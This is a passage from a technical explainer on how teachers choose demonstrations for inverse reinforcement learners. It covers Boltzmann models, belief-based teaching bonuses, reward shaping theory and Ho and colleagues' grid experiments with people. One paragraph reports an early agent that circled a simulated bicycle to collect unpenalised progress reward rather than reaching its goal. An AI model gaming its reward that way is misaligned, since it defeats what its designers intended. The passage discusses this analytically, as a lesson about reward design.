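The reason lies in how much φ_θ changes when θ changes. Take a simplified version of the two peaks in which the teacher chooses one of them for a single visit. The first is worth 1.0, and the robot wants to find out whether the second is worth 0.8 or 0.2. The table gives the probability that it expects her to choose the second peak in each case (again an illustration):

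| β | Second peak worth 0.8 | Second peak worth 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 1 | 45% | 31% | 14 points |
| 3 | 35% | 8% | 27 points |
| 20 | 1.8% | under 0.1% | under 2 points |
| infinite | 0% | 0% | none |

At β = 0 the robot assumes she moves at random, so it learns nothing about her weights from what she does. At infinite β it expects her to go to the best peak whatever the second one is worth, so it cannot infer the second peak's value from a visit to the best one. At intermediate β it expects clearly different behaviour for each of the second peak's two possible values, and she can choose her behaviour to match one of them.

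The teaching rule also breaks down at the same extremes. At β = 0, φ_θ is the same for every θ, so the bonus rewards every teacher for imitating the same random walk. As β approaches infinity, φ_θ approaches the feature counts of the expert's path, provided that a single path is best. That path then maximises the reward and has no penalty, so the teacher demonstrates it at any η. She has reason to behave differently from an expert only if the robot allows for some noise.

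Later theory supports the argument about large β. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner that sees the complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent can recover how the true reward ranks every policy. The same holds for maximum causal entropy, a close relative of the model in the grid experiments. A learner that sees a perfectly optimal policy can in general recover only which policies are best. These results assume the learner knows what the agent would do in every state, whereas the robot on the grid sees only one path and so has much less information.

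Skalse and Abate also prove that a learner with the wrong β still recovers the right ranking from a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy, because the mistake only scales the inferred reward up or down. This is compatible with the navigation result, where β did affect regret, because the theorem assumes that the agent is noisy in the way the learner supposes, apart from the value of β. The instructive teacher isn't noisy, since she deliberately picks one path to suit the learner's model.

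In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate a person who really is imperfect and a robot that knows exactly how. They construct decision problems with two actions in which a perfectly rational person's policy carries no information about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies it completely. In randomly generated problems with 64 possible reward functions, the robot also inferred the reward better from Boltzmann-noisy behaviour at β = 10 than from perfect behaviour, given enough observations. The benefit depends on the robot having the right model. When the person was systematically biased, for example short-sighted, and the robot treated her as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour.

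### The distance and the weight

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that regret is the correct measure of similarity, but they use squared distance instead because regret takes a lot of computation. Squared distance can give a different result from regret because it treats equal errors in different directions alike. In the two-peak illustration, visits of (4, 4) and of (6, 2) are equally far from (5, 3). The first make the peaks look equally good, so the robot settles for the nearer one too readily, and the second make it walk too far for the better one. Which mistake loses more reward depends on where the robot starts and how long it has, and the distance includes neither. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a target closer to regret. The teacher looks for the smallest set of demonstrations from which the learner's policy will perform about as well as her own,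 whether or not the learner recovers the exact weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the weight η before the game by cross-validation, trying several values on some sample problems and checking them on others. Since η = 0 gives the expert's behaviour, a teacher with a well-tuned η should seldom do worse than an expert on average. The experiment therefore shows that a good weight exists for these maps and that a designer can find it with a simulated learner and known rewards, but not how the teacher would do with a poor weight.

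A value of η that suits one task may not suit another, because reward grows in proportion to the length of the path, while squared distance grows with the square of that length. If every count in the two-peak illustration doubles, the expert path scores 18 − 100η and the instructive path scores 14.4 − 8η, so the instructive path starts to score higher at an η of about 0.039 instead of 0.078. Like the bonus in the kitchen example, the formula also doesn't account for how long the robot will keep working.

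In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested a similar trade-off on people, with the roles reversed. A simulated robot moved towards one of two objects, and viewers had to guess which. The robot can make its goal clearer by swinging wide of the other object, but this makes its path less efficient. In their mathematical model of the viewer, exaggerating the motion further can always make the goal clearer, so they capped how inefficient the path could be and tried seven caps, from 0 to 320.

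Across 297 usable responses, people's speed and accuracy improved only until the cap reached 40. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the movement and were more confident at a cap of 40 than at either extreme. Many who saw the most exaggerated movement seem to have stopped interpreting it as the model assumed. Dragan and Srinivasa found that viewers became more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object. The rule for the grid also limits exaggeration, because it penalizes the teacher for overshooting φ_θ, but this works only if φ_θ describes what the learner expects.

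### What the teacher has to know

To compute φ_θ, the simulated teacher needs the learner's features, its algorithm and its β. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) notes that most algorithms for choosing what to teach assume the same knowledge. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) designed one teacher with full knowledge of how the learner updates and another with very little. Their guarantee that the learner converges covers only the fully informed teacher.

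An experiment with human learners suggests that people can learn less when the teacher has the wrong model of them. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) had a simulated self-driving car teach people its driving style. The car always drove optimally for its own reward function and taught by choosing which traffic situations to show. Afterwards, people had to pick out the car's behaviour in new situations. When the car assumed that people made exact inferences, it showed only one example, because that was enough to rule out every other reward function. People learned significantly more when the car assumed that they could not tell apart trajectories that run close together on the road.

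The least successful models assumed that people confuse trajectories with similar rewards, although the differences between these kinds of model were only marginally significant. One of these models is mathematically equivalent to the maximum-entropy learner from the grid. A teacher who relies on it may do very well with a robot that runs the algorithm but much less well with other learners. Huang and colleagues also found that people who had seen only one kind of merge, for example the car merging in front of others but never behind them, tended to think it always merged that way. They did worse on the case they had not seen than people who had seen neither. The expert's path on the grid has a similar effect on the robot, which sees her stay at one peak and infers too much about the other.

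The navigation experiments involved no human teachers or learners, so they do not test the prediction that experienced users will teach this way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, suggests that for complicated robot tasks a person may find it easier to demonstrate the task nearly optimally than to teach optimally, since teaching also requires her to think about how the robot learns. Nobody can compute φ_θ in her head for ten overlapping features, though anyone might think of walking to both peaks.

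## Grass and pavement: paying the teacher for each rise in the learner's belief

The bonus on the grid scores a finished path by its feature counts. Another kind of bonus follows the learner's belief itself, one step at a time. Milli and Dragan use such a bonus, which they take from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. At each step the teacher earns

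$$r'_t = r_t + \kappa\,(b_{t+1}-b_t).$$

Here r_t is the task reward for step t, κ is the teaching weight, and b_t is the probability that a literal learner assigns to the true reward function just before step t. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the teacher earns an extra 0.2κ, and she loses 0.2κ if it falls by the same amount.

Milli and Dragan illustrate teaching with a robot that watches a person walk to learn whether it may walk on the grass. The robot already knows that pavement is allowed. A literal walker is equally likely to take either surface if grass is allowed too, and keeps to the pavement if it is forbidden. A teacher who knows that grass is allowed always walks on it, because only walking on the grass shows the robot that it is allowed.

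Suppose the robot starts with even odds. (The numbers from here on, including the costs, are worked out for illustration and do not come from either paper.) A walk on the grass raises its belief in "allowed" to 1, since nobody would walk there otherwise. A walk on the pavement lowers it:

$$P(\text{allowed}\mid\text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1}=\frac13.$$

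A literal walker who may use the grass therefore leaves the robot's belief at 1 half the time and at 1/3 the other half, while the teacher raises it to 1 every time.

When the two routes are equally good, any positive κ is enough to make her choose the grass. If the grass route costs her an extra c, perhaps because the grass is wet, she compares a bonus of κ(1 − 1/2) with one of κ(1/3 − 1/2). The difference is 2κ/3, so she accepts the wet grass when

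$$\tfrac23\,\kappa \ge c.$$

Both papers model the teacher's choices as Boltzmann-noisy, so at this threshold she is equally likely to take either route.

The threshold assumes that the robot doesn't know the grass is wet and expects a literal walker to use both surfaces equally. If it does know, it will expect her to take the pavement more often even when grass is allowed, say with probability q. Seeing her on the pavement then leaves its belief at q/(1 + q), and the condition becomes κ/(1 + q) ≥ c. As the grass gets wetter, q approaches 1 and the κ she needs rises from 1.5c towards 2c, because a walk on the pavement misleads the robot less when there is an obvious reason for it, which leaves her less to correct.

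### The learner's belief as part of the state

The teacher earns κ/2 the first time she walks on the grass and nothing the second time she walks over the same grass, because the robot is already certain by then. Her position and action are the same both times but the reward differs, so a Markov decision process whose states are only positions can't describe her problem.

Ho and colleagues solve this by adding the learner's belief to the state, and they call the result an observer-belief Markov decision process. Each state pairs the state of the world with the learner's probability distribution over possible reward functions. When the teacher acts, the world moves to its next state with the usual probabilities. The learner's belief then becomes the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for a literal learner who has seen that step. The teacher plans over these pairs, so she can foresee both where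 an action will take her and how it will change the learner's belief.

Like the imaginary coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' POMDP, the teacher plans over beliefs, but the coordinator plans over its own belief, whereas the teacher knows θ and plans over the learner's. Ho and colleagues point out that, as a result, the value of a belief need not be a convex function made of flat pieces, as standard POMDP methods require. They therefore compute approximate values at a finite set of points in the space of beliefs.

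Even with probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, eight possible reward functions give 19,448 different beliefs, and the teacher needs a plan for each of them at every position. In the later *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues reduce this number by modeling only the beliefs the learner is likely to reach from its starting point.

The model also assumes that the teacher always knows what the learner believes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true and that an unsure teacher might behave in ways their model cannot explain. For instance, if the robot may have looked away during the walk on the grass, the teacher can't tell whether a second walk would be worth κ/2 or nothing.

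Miura and Zilberstein generalised the idea in 2021 with observer-aware Markov decision processes. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes these as allowing any rule that turns a history of states and actions into the observer's belief, and any objective that depends on that belief. Miura and Zilberstein use them for agents designed to make their goal clear and for agents designed to be easy to predict.

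### Adding up an episode

Suppose an episode has T steps and no discounting. Each belief in the middle of the episode then appears twice in the sum of the bonuses, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\kappa\,(b_{t+1}-b_t)=\kappa\,(b_T-b_0).$$

A sum that collapses in this way is called a *telescoping* sum. The teacher cannot change b₀, so her total bonus depends only on the learner's final belief in the truth. If she walks once on the grass and once on the pavement, she earns κ/2 in total, whichever comes first. If she starts on the pavement, she loses κ/6 there and then earns 2κ/3 on the grass.

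With a discount factor γ below 1, the order does matter. Collecting the terms for each belief gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\kappa\,(b_{t+1}-b_t)=\kappa\Big[\gamma^{T-1}b_T-b_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}b_t\Big].$$

The last term rewards her for every step at which the learner already strongly believes the truth, so she wants to inform the learner early. At γ = 0.9, the discount that Ho and colleagues use for their simulated teacher, going on the grass first earns 0.50κ and going on the pavement first earns about 0.43κ. She would give up as much as 0.067κ of other reward to make the informative trip first.

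Discounting doesn't give the teacher a reason to prolong the episode once the learner has understood, because further steps with an unchanged belief bring no bonus. In the formula, a longer episode adds terms to the sum but reduces the weight on b_T by the same amount.

A bonus of κb at each step, for the level of the learner's belief instead of the change in it, would reward the teacher for lingering, though a designer might think it simpler. With κ = 1, no discounting and a penalty of 0.1 per step, a teacher whose learner is certain of the truth would gain 0.9 from every extra step. She would therefore never go to her destination if reaching it ended the episode.

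Rewarding rises in the learner's belief without penalising falls would also go wrong. If the learner allows for slips, and so never becomes completely certain, the teacher could mislead it a little, lose nothing, correct it, collect the bonus and start again. The same problem arose in an early reinforcement learning experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whom Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

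### Why a teacher would pace up and down

The teacher can prove that grass is allowed by walking on it once, but when grass is forbidden, nothing she does can prove it. Each walk on the pavement is twice as likely if grass is forbidden as if it is allowed, so each walk doubles the odds that grass is forbidden. The factor by which an observation multiplies the odds is called the *likelihood ratio*, and here it is 2.

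Suppose she can pace along a strip of pavement beside the lawn before she sets off, and each pass reduces her reward by 0.1. The robot treats each pass as a separate choice between grass and pavement.

| Passes | Belief in "forbidden" | Rise from the last pass | Rise minus cost, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | – | – |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.167 | +0.067 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 0.133 | +0.033 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 0.089 | −0.011 |

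With κ = 1 and no discounting, she makes two passes and then leaves. A larger κ makes her pace more, though not in proportion. She makes four passes at κ = 2, six at κ = 10 and nine at κ = 100. The total bonus cannot exceed κ/2, and once the learner is nearly certain, each further pass closes only about half of the remaining gap to certainty.

She stands on the same spot before each pass, so a fixed rule that assigns one action to each spot would have her pace for ever or not at all. If the rule also depends on the learner's belief, it can have her pace when that belief is 1/2 or 2/3 and leave when it reaches 4/5. Ho and colleagues point out that such repetition is not Markov in the state of the world, but is Markov once the state includes the observer's belief.

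An ordinary walker would hardly ever pace up and down, whether or not grass is allowed. If pacing is equally improbable under both hypotheses, the improbability cancels in Bayes' rule, and a literal learner only counts how often the teacher chose not to step on the grass. Looping therefore works only if the teacher can return to her starting point without suggesting the opposite of what she wants to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues had already predicted looping under this condition when extra steps carried almost no penalty, and people in their experiments did loop. Once the formula also includes the task reward, the reward lost on each loop determines when the teacher stops.

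How much she loops also depends on how much evidence the learner takes from each pass. If the likelihood ratio were 100, one pass would bring the belief to 0.99 and a second would not be worth 0.1. If it were 1.2, even the first pass would raise the belief by less than 0.05, so she wouldn't loop at all. At the limit, a learner that takes her steps for random movement learns nothing from them, and she gets no bonus. Ho and colleagues use this to build a comparison model without teaching, setting the learner's β to 1/1000 so that almost all of the teacher's reward comes from the task.

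In Ho and colleagues' simulations of teaching, the teacher plans for a learner that assumes a β of 1/3, while the simulated ordinary walker has a β of 12.5, so the learner expects far more noise than an ordinary walker produces. Ho and colleagues chose these values because the resulting paths looked similar to people's, and they state no value for κ. Since κ, β and the discount factor all affect how much the teacher repeats herself, we can't infer from the resemblance how much people value a rise in someone's belief.

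The teacher also has to plan several passes ahead. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of only 1/9 that grass is forbidden. The first pass raises this to 1/5, and at κ = 1 the bonus of 0.089 is smaller than the penalty for making the pass. A teacher who looked only one pass ahead would therefore make none. But the next passes bring larger gains, since evidence shifts a belief most when it is near 1/2. Five passes raise the belief to 4/5, for a total bonus of 0.689 and a total penalty of 0.5, so a teacher who plans ahead will make all five.

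### A formula that ought to change nothing

The bonus has almost the form that reinforcement learning researchers use when they want an extra reward *not* to change what an agent ends up doing. Rewards for a distant goal can make learning slow, and designers often add smaller rewards along the way. They call this *reward shaping*. As the bicycle shows, the agent may then learn to collect the small rewards and neglect the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and adds

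$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

The proof in Klassen's slides starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q-value of an action as its expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

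Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other added reward may change the optimal policy unless the designer can assume more about the decision process. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result, finding that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions between states.

We can set Φ = κb, where κ is the teaching weight and b is the learner's belief in the truth. This is a valid potential because the belief is part of the teacher's state. Without discounting, F is κ(b_{t+1} − b_t), which is exactly the bonus. The teacher walks through wet grass and paces up and down, even though the theorem seems to imply that she should behave like an expert.

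The theorem doesn't apply here because the teacher's episodes can end in many different states. For γ = 1, it assumes that every policy eventually leads to a single absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it receives no further reward. But the teacher can arrive at her destination with the robot's belief at 1 or at 1/3, and these are different final states.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what happens in such cases. If an episode stops at state s_N after N steps, the shaped total differs from the original total by

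$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), but it can affect which state it ends in, so the first term can change its policy. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth 1000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly picks the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Grześ notes that a time limit creates the same problem, because whatever state the agent is in when time runs out becomes a final state.

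For the undiscounted teaching bonus, this leftover term is κb_T. All of the teaching comes from it.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. Applied to the teacher, this means taking back κ times the learner's belief on the last step. On the walk with even odds and no discounting, she would get:

| Route | Bonus during the walk | Taken back at the end | Total |
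|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | +κ/2 | −κ | −κ/2 |
| Pavement | −κ/6 | −κ/3 | −κ/2 |

The total bonus is now −κb₀ on every path, so the teacher no longer gains anything from the grass, whatever the value of κ. With discounting, the invariant version gives a bonus of κ(γb_{t+1} − b_t) at each step and also treats the final belief as zero. Simply withholding the bonus on the last step would not have this effect, because the teacher would just finish the lesson one step sooner. Grześ had earlier proposed something similar but later found that it fails, since the states just before the end can also differ in potential.

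Discounting gives a second reason why the bonus changes behaviour, and this one applies even if the episode never ends. Ho and colleagues pay for b_{t+1} − b_t, without the γ that the theorem requires. Their bonus splits into two parts:

$$\kappa\,(b_{t+1}-b_t)=\kappa\,(\gamma b_{t+1}-b_t)+\kappa\,(1-\gamma)\,b_{t+1}.$$

The first part is potential-based and, over an endless episode, doesn't change the optimal policy. The second rewards the teacher at every step for the level of the learner's belief. At γ = 0.9, this reward is a tenth of κ times the belief. When the belief stops changing, the first part becomes a penalty that cancels this reward, so the complete bonus doesn't encourage the teacher to linger, as a reward for the level alone would.

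The bonus is meant to change what the teacher does, so none of this is a fault in it. A fully invariant version would be useless for that purpose, though it might help in training an artificial teacher that already shares in the learner's later reward. Such a teacher has a reason to teach without any bonus, but it may take a long time to discover this by trial and error because the reward comes so late. A potential based on the learner's belief would give it an earlier signal without changing its best policy. Ng and colleagues report that well-chosen potentials can shorten learning substantially, though their results are for ordinary tasks, not teaching.

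### Believing the truth and acting well

Because the bonus changes behaviour only through the leftover term, it matters a great deal whether b_T is worth rewarding. In the paperclip game, rewarding b_T can favour the wrong action. At θ = 0.49, making one paperclip and one staple leads to a total reward of 51, while making two staples leads to only 46.92. But one of each leaves a literal learner certain that θ is 0.5, so its belief in the true value is zero, whereas after two staples it still considers 0.49 possible. The belief bonus therefore favours two staples.

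If r includes only the teacher's own turn, two staples also earn slightly more task reward (1.02 versus 1.00), so she makes them at every κ. If r also includes the robot's production, she switches from the better action to the worse one when κ is large enough.

How large depends on how the designer represents θ, which has no bearing on the task. Since θ is continuous, its exact value has probability zero, so the designer has to use either a probability density or a list of separate values. With a density, two staples leave 2 at the true value and one of each leaves 0, so she switches to two staples once 2κ exceeds 4.08, at a κ of 2.04. With a list of the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, two staples leave a probability of only 1/50 on 0.49, and she switches at a κ of 204. A finer list would raise that threshold further, so the same weight can be far too strong under one representation and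 almost irrelevant under another.

The false certainty is an extreme case, because it comes from a learner that expects no errors at all. If the learner instead assumes a Boltzmann expert with β = 10, making one of each raises the density at 0.49 from 1 to about 5.4, while making two staples lowers it to about 0.86, so the bonus favours the right action. But at θ = 0.40, one of each leaves a density of 1.94 and two staples leave 1.85, so the bonus slightly favours one of each. As with the squared-error bonus, that choice reduces this teacher's reward on the robot's turn by 4. Once κ passes about 2.1, a teacher who counts only her own turn and the bonus makes one of each, which is the worse lesson.

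In the grass example, the robot's belief can improve without changing what the robot does. Suppose the robot can later take a short cut across the lawn, which gains 1 if grass is allowed and loses 4 if it is forbidden. It should cross only if its belief in "allowed" is above 0.8, so at even odds it stays on the pavement. A teacher who paces twice to show that grass is forbidden therefore loses 0.2 without changing the robot's decision. When grass is allowed, the teacher's walk across it does change the decision, and the robot gains 1 on every later trip.

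The belief bonus fits better when the aim is for the learner to name the right reward function, which is how Milli and Dragan score their experiment. Even then the fit is imperfect, because their robot names whichever reward function it considers most likely. Once its belief in "forbidden" reaches 2/3, its answer is correct, and the second pass along the pavement only increases its confidence.

A bonus for useful lessons would replace b with U(b), the true value of what the learner would do if it held that belief. The sum still telescopes, to κ(U(b_T) − U(b₀)). In the paperclip game at θ = 0.49, U is 50 after one of each and 45.9 after two staples, so with κ = 1 the better action comes out ahead by the full 4.08. A belief that grass is allowed is worth 1 for each later trip if it is above 0.8, and nothing if it is below. But to compute U, the teacher has to know which decisions the learner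 will face and how often, while computing b requires only a model of how the learner interprets her actions.

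## Coloured tiles: what people do when they are asked to teach

The teachers in the map and lawn examples existed only in formulas and simulations. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues paid some people to reach a goal on a small on-screen grid and others to reach it while showing a partner what the goal was. The paper's model of the second group's behaviour is older and simpler than the belief bonus.

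### From doing to showing

The model starts from the same inference as the kitchen example. A person who is only doing the task follows the Boltzmann model, and P_do(τ | θ), the probability of her whole path τ, is the product of the probabilities of its actions. An observer who is a literal learner, with equal initial belief in every reward function, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{obs}}(\theta\mid\tau)=\frac{P_{\text{do}}(\tau\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P_{\text{do}}(\tau\mid\theta')}.$$

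Finally, a person who is showing the task favours paths that would give this observer a strong belief in the truth:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{P_{\text{obs}}(\theta\mid\tau)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\tau'}P_{\text{obs}}(\theta\mid\tau')^{\alpha}}.$$

The exponent α sets how strongly she favours the clearest paths. At α = 0 she picks a path at random, at α = 1 she picks each path in proportion to the belief it produces, and at a very large α she always takes the clearest one.

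Ho and colleagues work through an example on a grid three squares wide and two high. The teacher starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the two possible goals are the top corners. She can reach the left goal in two steps by either an outer path, sideways and then up, or an inner path, up and then sideways.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person who wants the left goal takes each of these paths 30% of the time. A person who wants the right goal mistakenly takes the inner path to the left goal 6% of the time and the outer path 2% of the time. The inner path is the more likely mistake because its first step is also a good step towards the right goal. The table gives the choices of a teacher who wants to show the left goal.

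| Path | Observer's belief in "left" | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left goal, outer | 94% | 25% | 47% | 76% |
| Left goal, inner | 83% | 25% | 42% | 24% |
| Right goal, inner | 17% | 25% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Right goal, outer | 6% | 25% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Ho and colleagues prove that the outer path in this grid is the more convincing one whenever the observer expects Boltzmann behaviour. As on the map, the observer must allow for some noise, because either path to the left goal would fully convince an observer who expected perfect behaviour.

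At α = 1, the teacher walks to the wrong goal 11% of the time, although she would earn nothing there, because the formula has no term for what she earns. Raising a belief to the power α is the same as applying the Boltzmann model with the logarithm of the belief in place of the Q-value, so her only aim is to inform the observer. The task affects her choice only through what the observer expects and through two limits on the paths she considers. A path must not exceed a maximum length, and the probability that a person doing the task would take it must exceed some minimum under at least one reward function.

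### Three possible goals

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and dropped one because of missing data. Participants moved a marker on a grid with three possible goals. They first had to find the reward without being told where it was. The researchers then split them into two groups, and each person did nine rounds, three for each goal. The Do group learned where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The Show group got the same information and had to show it to a partner, and their bonus was to depend on how well the partner did.

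For two of the goals, one route was clearer than the other. For example, a person heading for the upper right goal could go right first, but so could someone heading for the goal in the lower right corner, so going up first is clearer. Out of three rounds per goal, the Show group took the clearer route 1.82 times on average (61%) and the Do group 1.05 times (35%), a significant difference (p < 0.001).

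The Show group still took the ambiguous way in almost four rounds out of ten, even though the clearer way was no longer than the ambiguous one. Habits of movement also affected which way people took. Across the two groups, people took the clearer way more often for one of these goals (1.73 times) than for the other (1.15).

For the lower right goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but Ho and colleagues noticed that more people in the Show group swerved, changing direction more than once on the way. People in the Show group swerved in an average of 0.83 rounds each, compared with 0.26 in the Do group (p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that people zigzagged because a staircase is the nearest thing to a straight diagonal line on a grid, and so the best way to signal that they were going directly to that corner. They tested for this difference only after noticing it in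 the data, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had predicted.

If the suggestion is right, these people expected their partner to notice the shape of the whole path. The model's observer multiplies the probabilities of single steps, so a staircase shape adds no information beyond the steps themselves.

### Which colours are safe

In the second experiment, participants had to teach something less obvious than a goal, which an observer can identify once someone reaches it. Each round took place on a grid of white, orange, purple and cyan tiles and ended at a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Each of the other three colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (a loss of 2 points per step), giving eight possible reward functions.

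As with the grass in the earlier example, the observer learns much more from seeing someone step on a colour than from seeing them keep off it. An efficient path may touch only one safe colour, leaving the observer unsure about the others. The model therefore favours detours through every safe colour, staying on safe coloured tiles when white ones are available, and going back and forth between two safe colours.

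Ho and colleagues again recruited 60 people and analysed the 58 with complete data, 29 in each group. Everyone first played as a learner, once for each of the eight reward functions. They found out by trial and error which colours were dangerous, then used that knowledge on a new grid, so they knew from experience what a beginner needs to find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would teach. These participants had at least some of that experience, but they taught because the instructions asked them to.

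In the main rounds, both groups knew which colours were safe and earned 2 cents a point. The Show group was also told that another person would watch their moves without seeing the points, then play on a different grid, and that this partner's points would be added to the teacher's bonus. A partner's point was therefore worth as much to the teacher as one of her own. This is close to the shared reward of the assistance game, with no separate payment for what the partner came to believe.

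The groups behaved differently in several ways:

| Measure | Show | Do |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 1.38 | 0.10 |

Each difference is significant at p < 0.01. Entropy is zero when all of a person's coloured steps are on one colour, and rises as she spreads them more evenly across colours. In half of the reward functions at most one colour is safe, which leaves little variety to show and keeps both averages low.

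The returns are the looping the model predicted, and they show by far the largest difference. But probably not everyone looped. Ho and colleagues report a test statistic of t = 2.82 for this difference, which is smaller than such a gap would produce if everyone in the Show group had looped about equally, so a few people who looped a lot may account for much of the average.

The groups did not differ in the points they won (p = 0.80). People could teach by taking extra steps on safe tiles, which took a moment but lost them no points. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how much reward a person would give up to teach, which is what a teaching weight is supposed to measure.

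The teachers also had to imagine their learner. Nobody responded while they moved, and they never found out whether they had been clear. Ho and colleagues explain in a later article, *Communication in Action*, that they paid the bonuses as if every partner had done as well as possible. A careless teacher therefore earned as much from her partner as a careful one, though the participants could not have known this.

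### How well the models fit

To test the showing model on whole paths, Ho and colleagues compared it with a standard planner, a Boltzmann model of a person who is only doing the task. The planner fitted the Do group better, even though it had one adjustable parameter and the showing model had four. The showing model fitted the Show group better. The planner's randomness could be adjusted to fit the data, so the Show group's detours were not simply noise.

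But they fitted those numbers separately for each reward function in each group, choosing the values that worked best for the median participant. In the Show group, the best α was 1 for five of the reward functions and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. The same 29 people produced all these paths, and it is hard to believe they cared twenty times as much about clarity when purple was the dangerous colour as when all three colours were safe. The fitted α must partly compensate for something else the model gets wrong.

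The model with the belief bonus allowed a better test. The 2016 model has to list every path it considers, which is impractical for people who wandered for more than 25 steps. The belief-bonus model doesn't need this list, and it also takes the points into account. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho and colleagues fitted it to the 2016 data, one person and round at a time, and compared it with their task-only version, whose observer learns almost nothing from the teacher's moves. They could reject the task-only version for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show group, but for only one in the Do group.

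*Communication in Action* also fitted a single set of parameters to all of each person's rounds. The teaching model has three more parameters than the task-only model, so by chance alone it should improve the fit statistic by about 3 per person. The average improvement was 3.5 in the Do group, hardly more than chance, and 13.5 in the Show group. Ho and colleagues randomly shuffled people between the groups 10,000 times and never got a difference as large as the real one.

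This is much stronger evidence than the 2016 fits that the instruction to teach changed how people planned, but it is weaker evidence for the particular formula. The behaviour of someone following a rule of thumb such as "touch every safe colour before you finish" would also be hard to explain as doing only the task, and following that rule doesn't require thinking about anyone's beliefs.

The estimated teaching weight was higher in the Show group, as expected (p < 0.05), but its size means little. In the model, a detour over safe tiles lowers the teacher's reward only because it delays the 10 points at the end, which are discounted over time. The real participants got the full 10 points however long they took.

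### What the learners learned

To test whether demonstrations that looked instructive did teach, Ho and colleagues first gave the paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, an existing algorithm that fits feature weights to the observed path, as the robot on the map did. Although the algorithm was not designed for demonstrations meant to teach, its estimates were closer to the true weights when it learned from people who were showing than from people who were doing. The same was true of paths generated by the two models.

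They had also restricted the algorithm so that no colour could have a value above zero, which is what a safe tile is worth. This probably helped, because someone who circles between orange and cyan looks as if she is earning points there, and without the restriction the algorithm might have given those colours positive values. They measured success by the distance between the weights, but the experiment with radial features showed that an estimate can be close without leading to good actions.

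For the 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 recorded paths to observers. Each observer saw an animation of one path, without the points, and then judged whether each colour was safe. The researchers told only half of the observers that the person on the screen knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Both halves saw paths from both groups, so some observers were told that a person was trying to teach them when that person was not.

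Seeing a path from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, and being told to expect a lesson multiplied them by 1.14. Ho and colleagues call these increases in accuracy, but they come from a logistic regression, which measures odds. If an observer would otherwise be right 75% of the time, the first effect would raise that to about 82% and the second to about 77%. Each also raised people's confidence by around 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

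So what the teacher did mattered a good deal more than what the learner knew about her intentions. Telling learners that the other person was teaching also had an effect that was only just significant (p < 0.05). Ho and colleagues found no significant difference between how much this helped when it was true and when it was false, which is puzzling because it ought to help mainly when it is true. Perhaps the instruction made people watch more carefully.

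The teacher and observer saw the same grid in the same colours, which made the lesson easier to follow. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used another cooperative teaching game to test what happens when a teacher and learner perceive things differently. The mismatch hurt teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions.

### When a lesson can cost points

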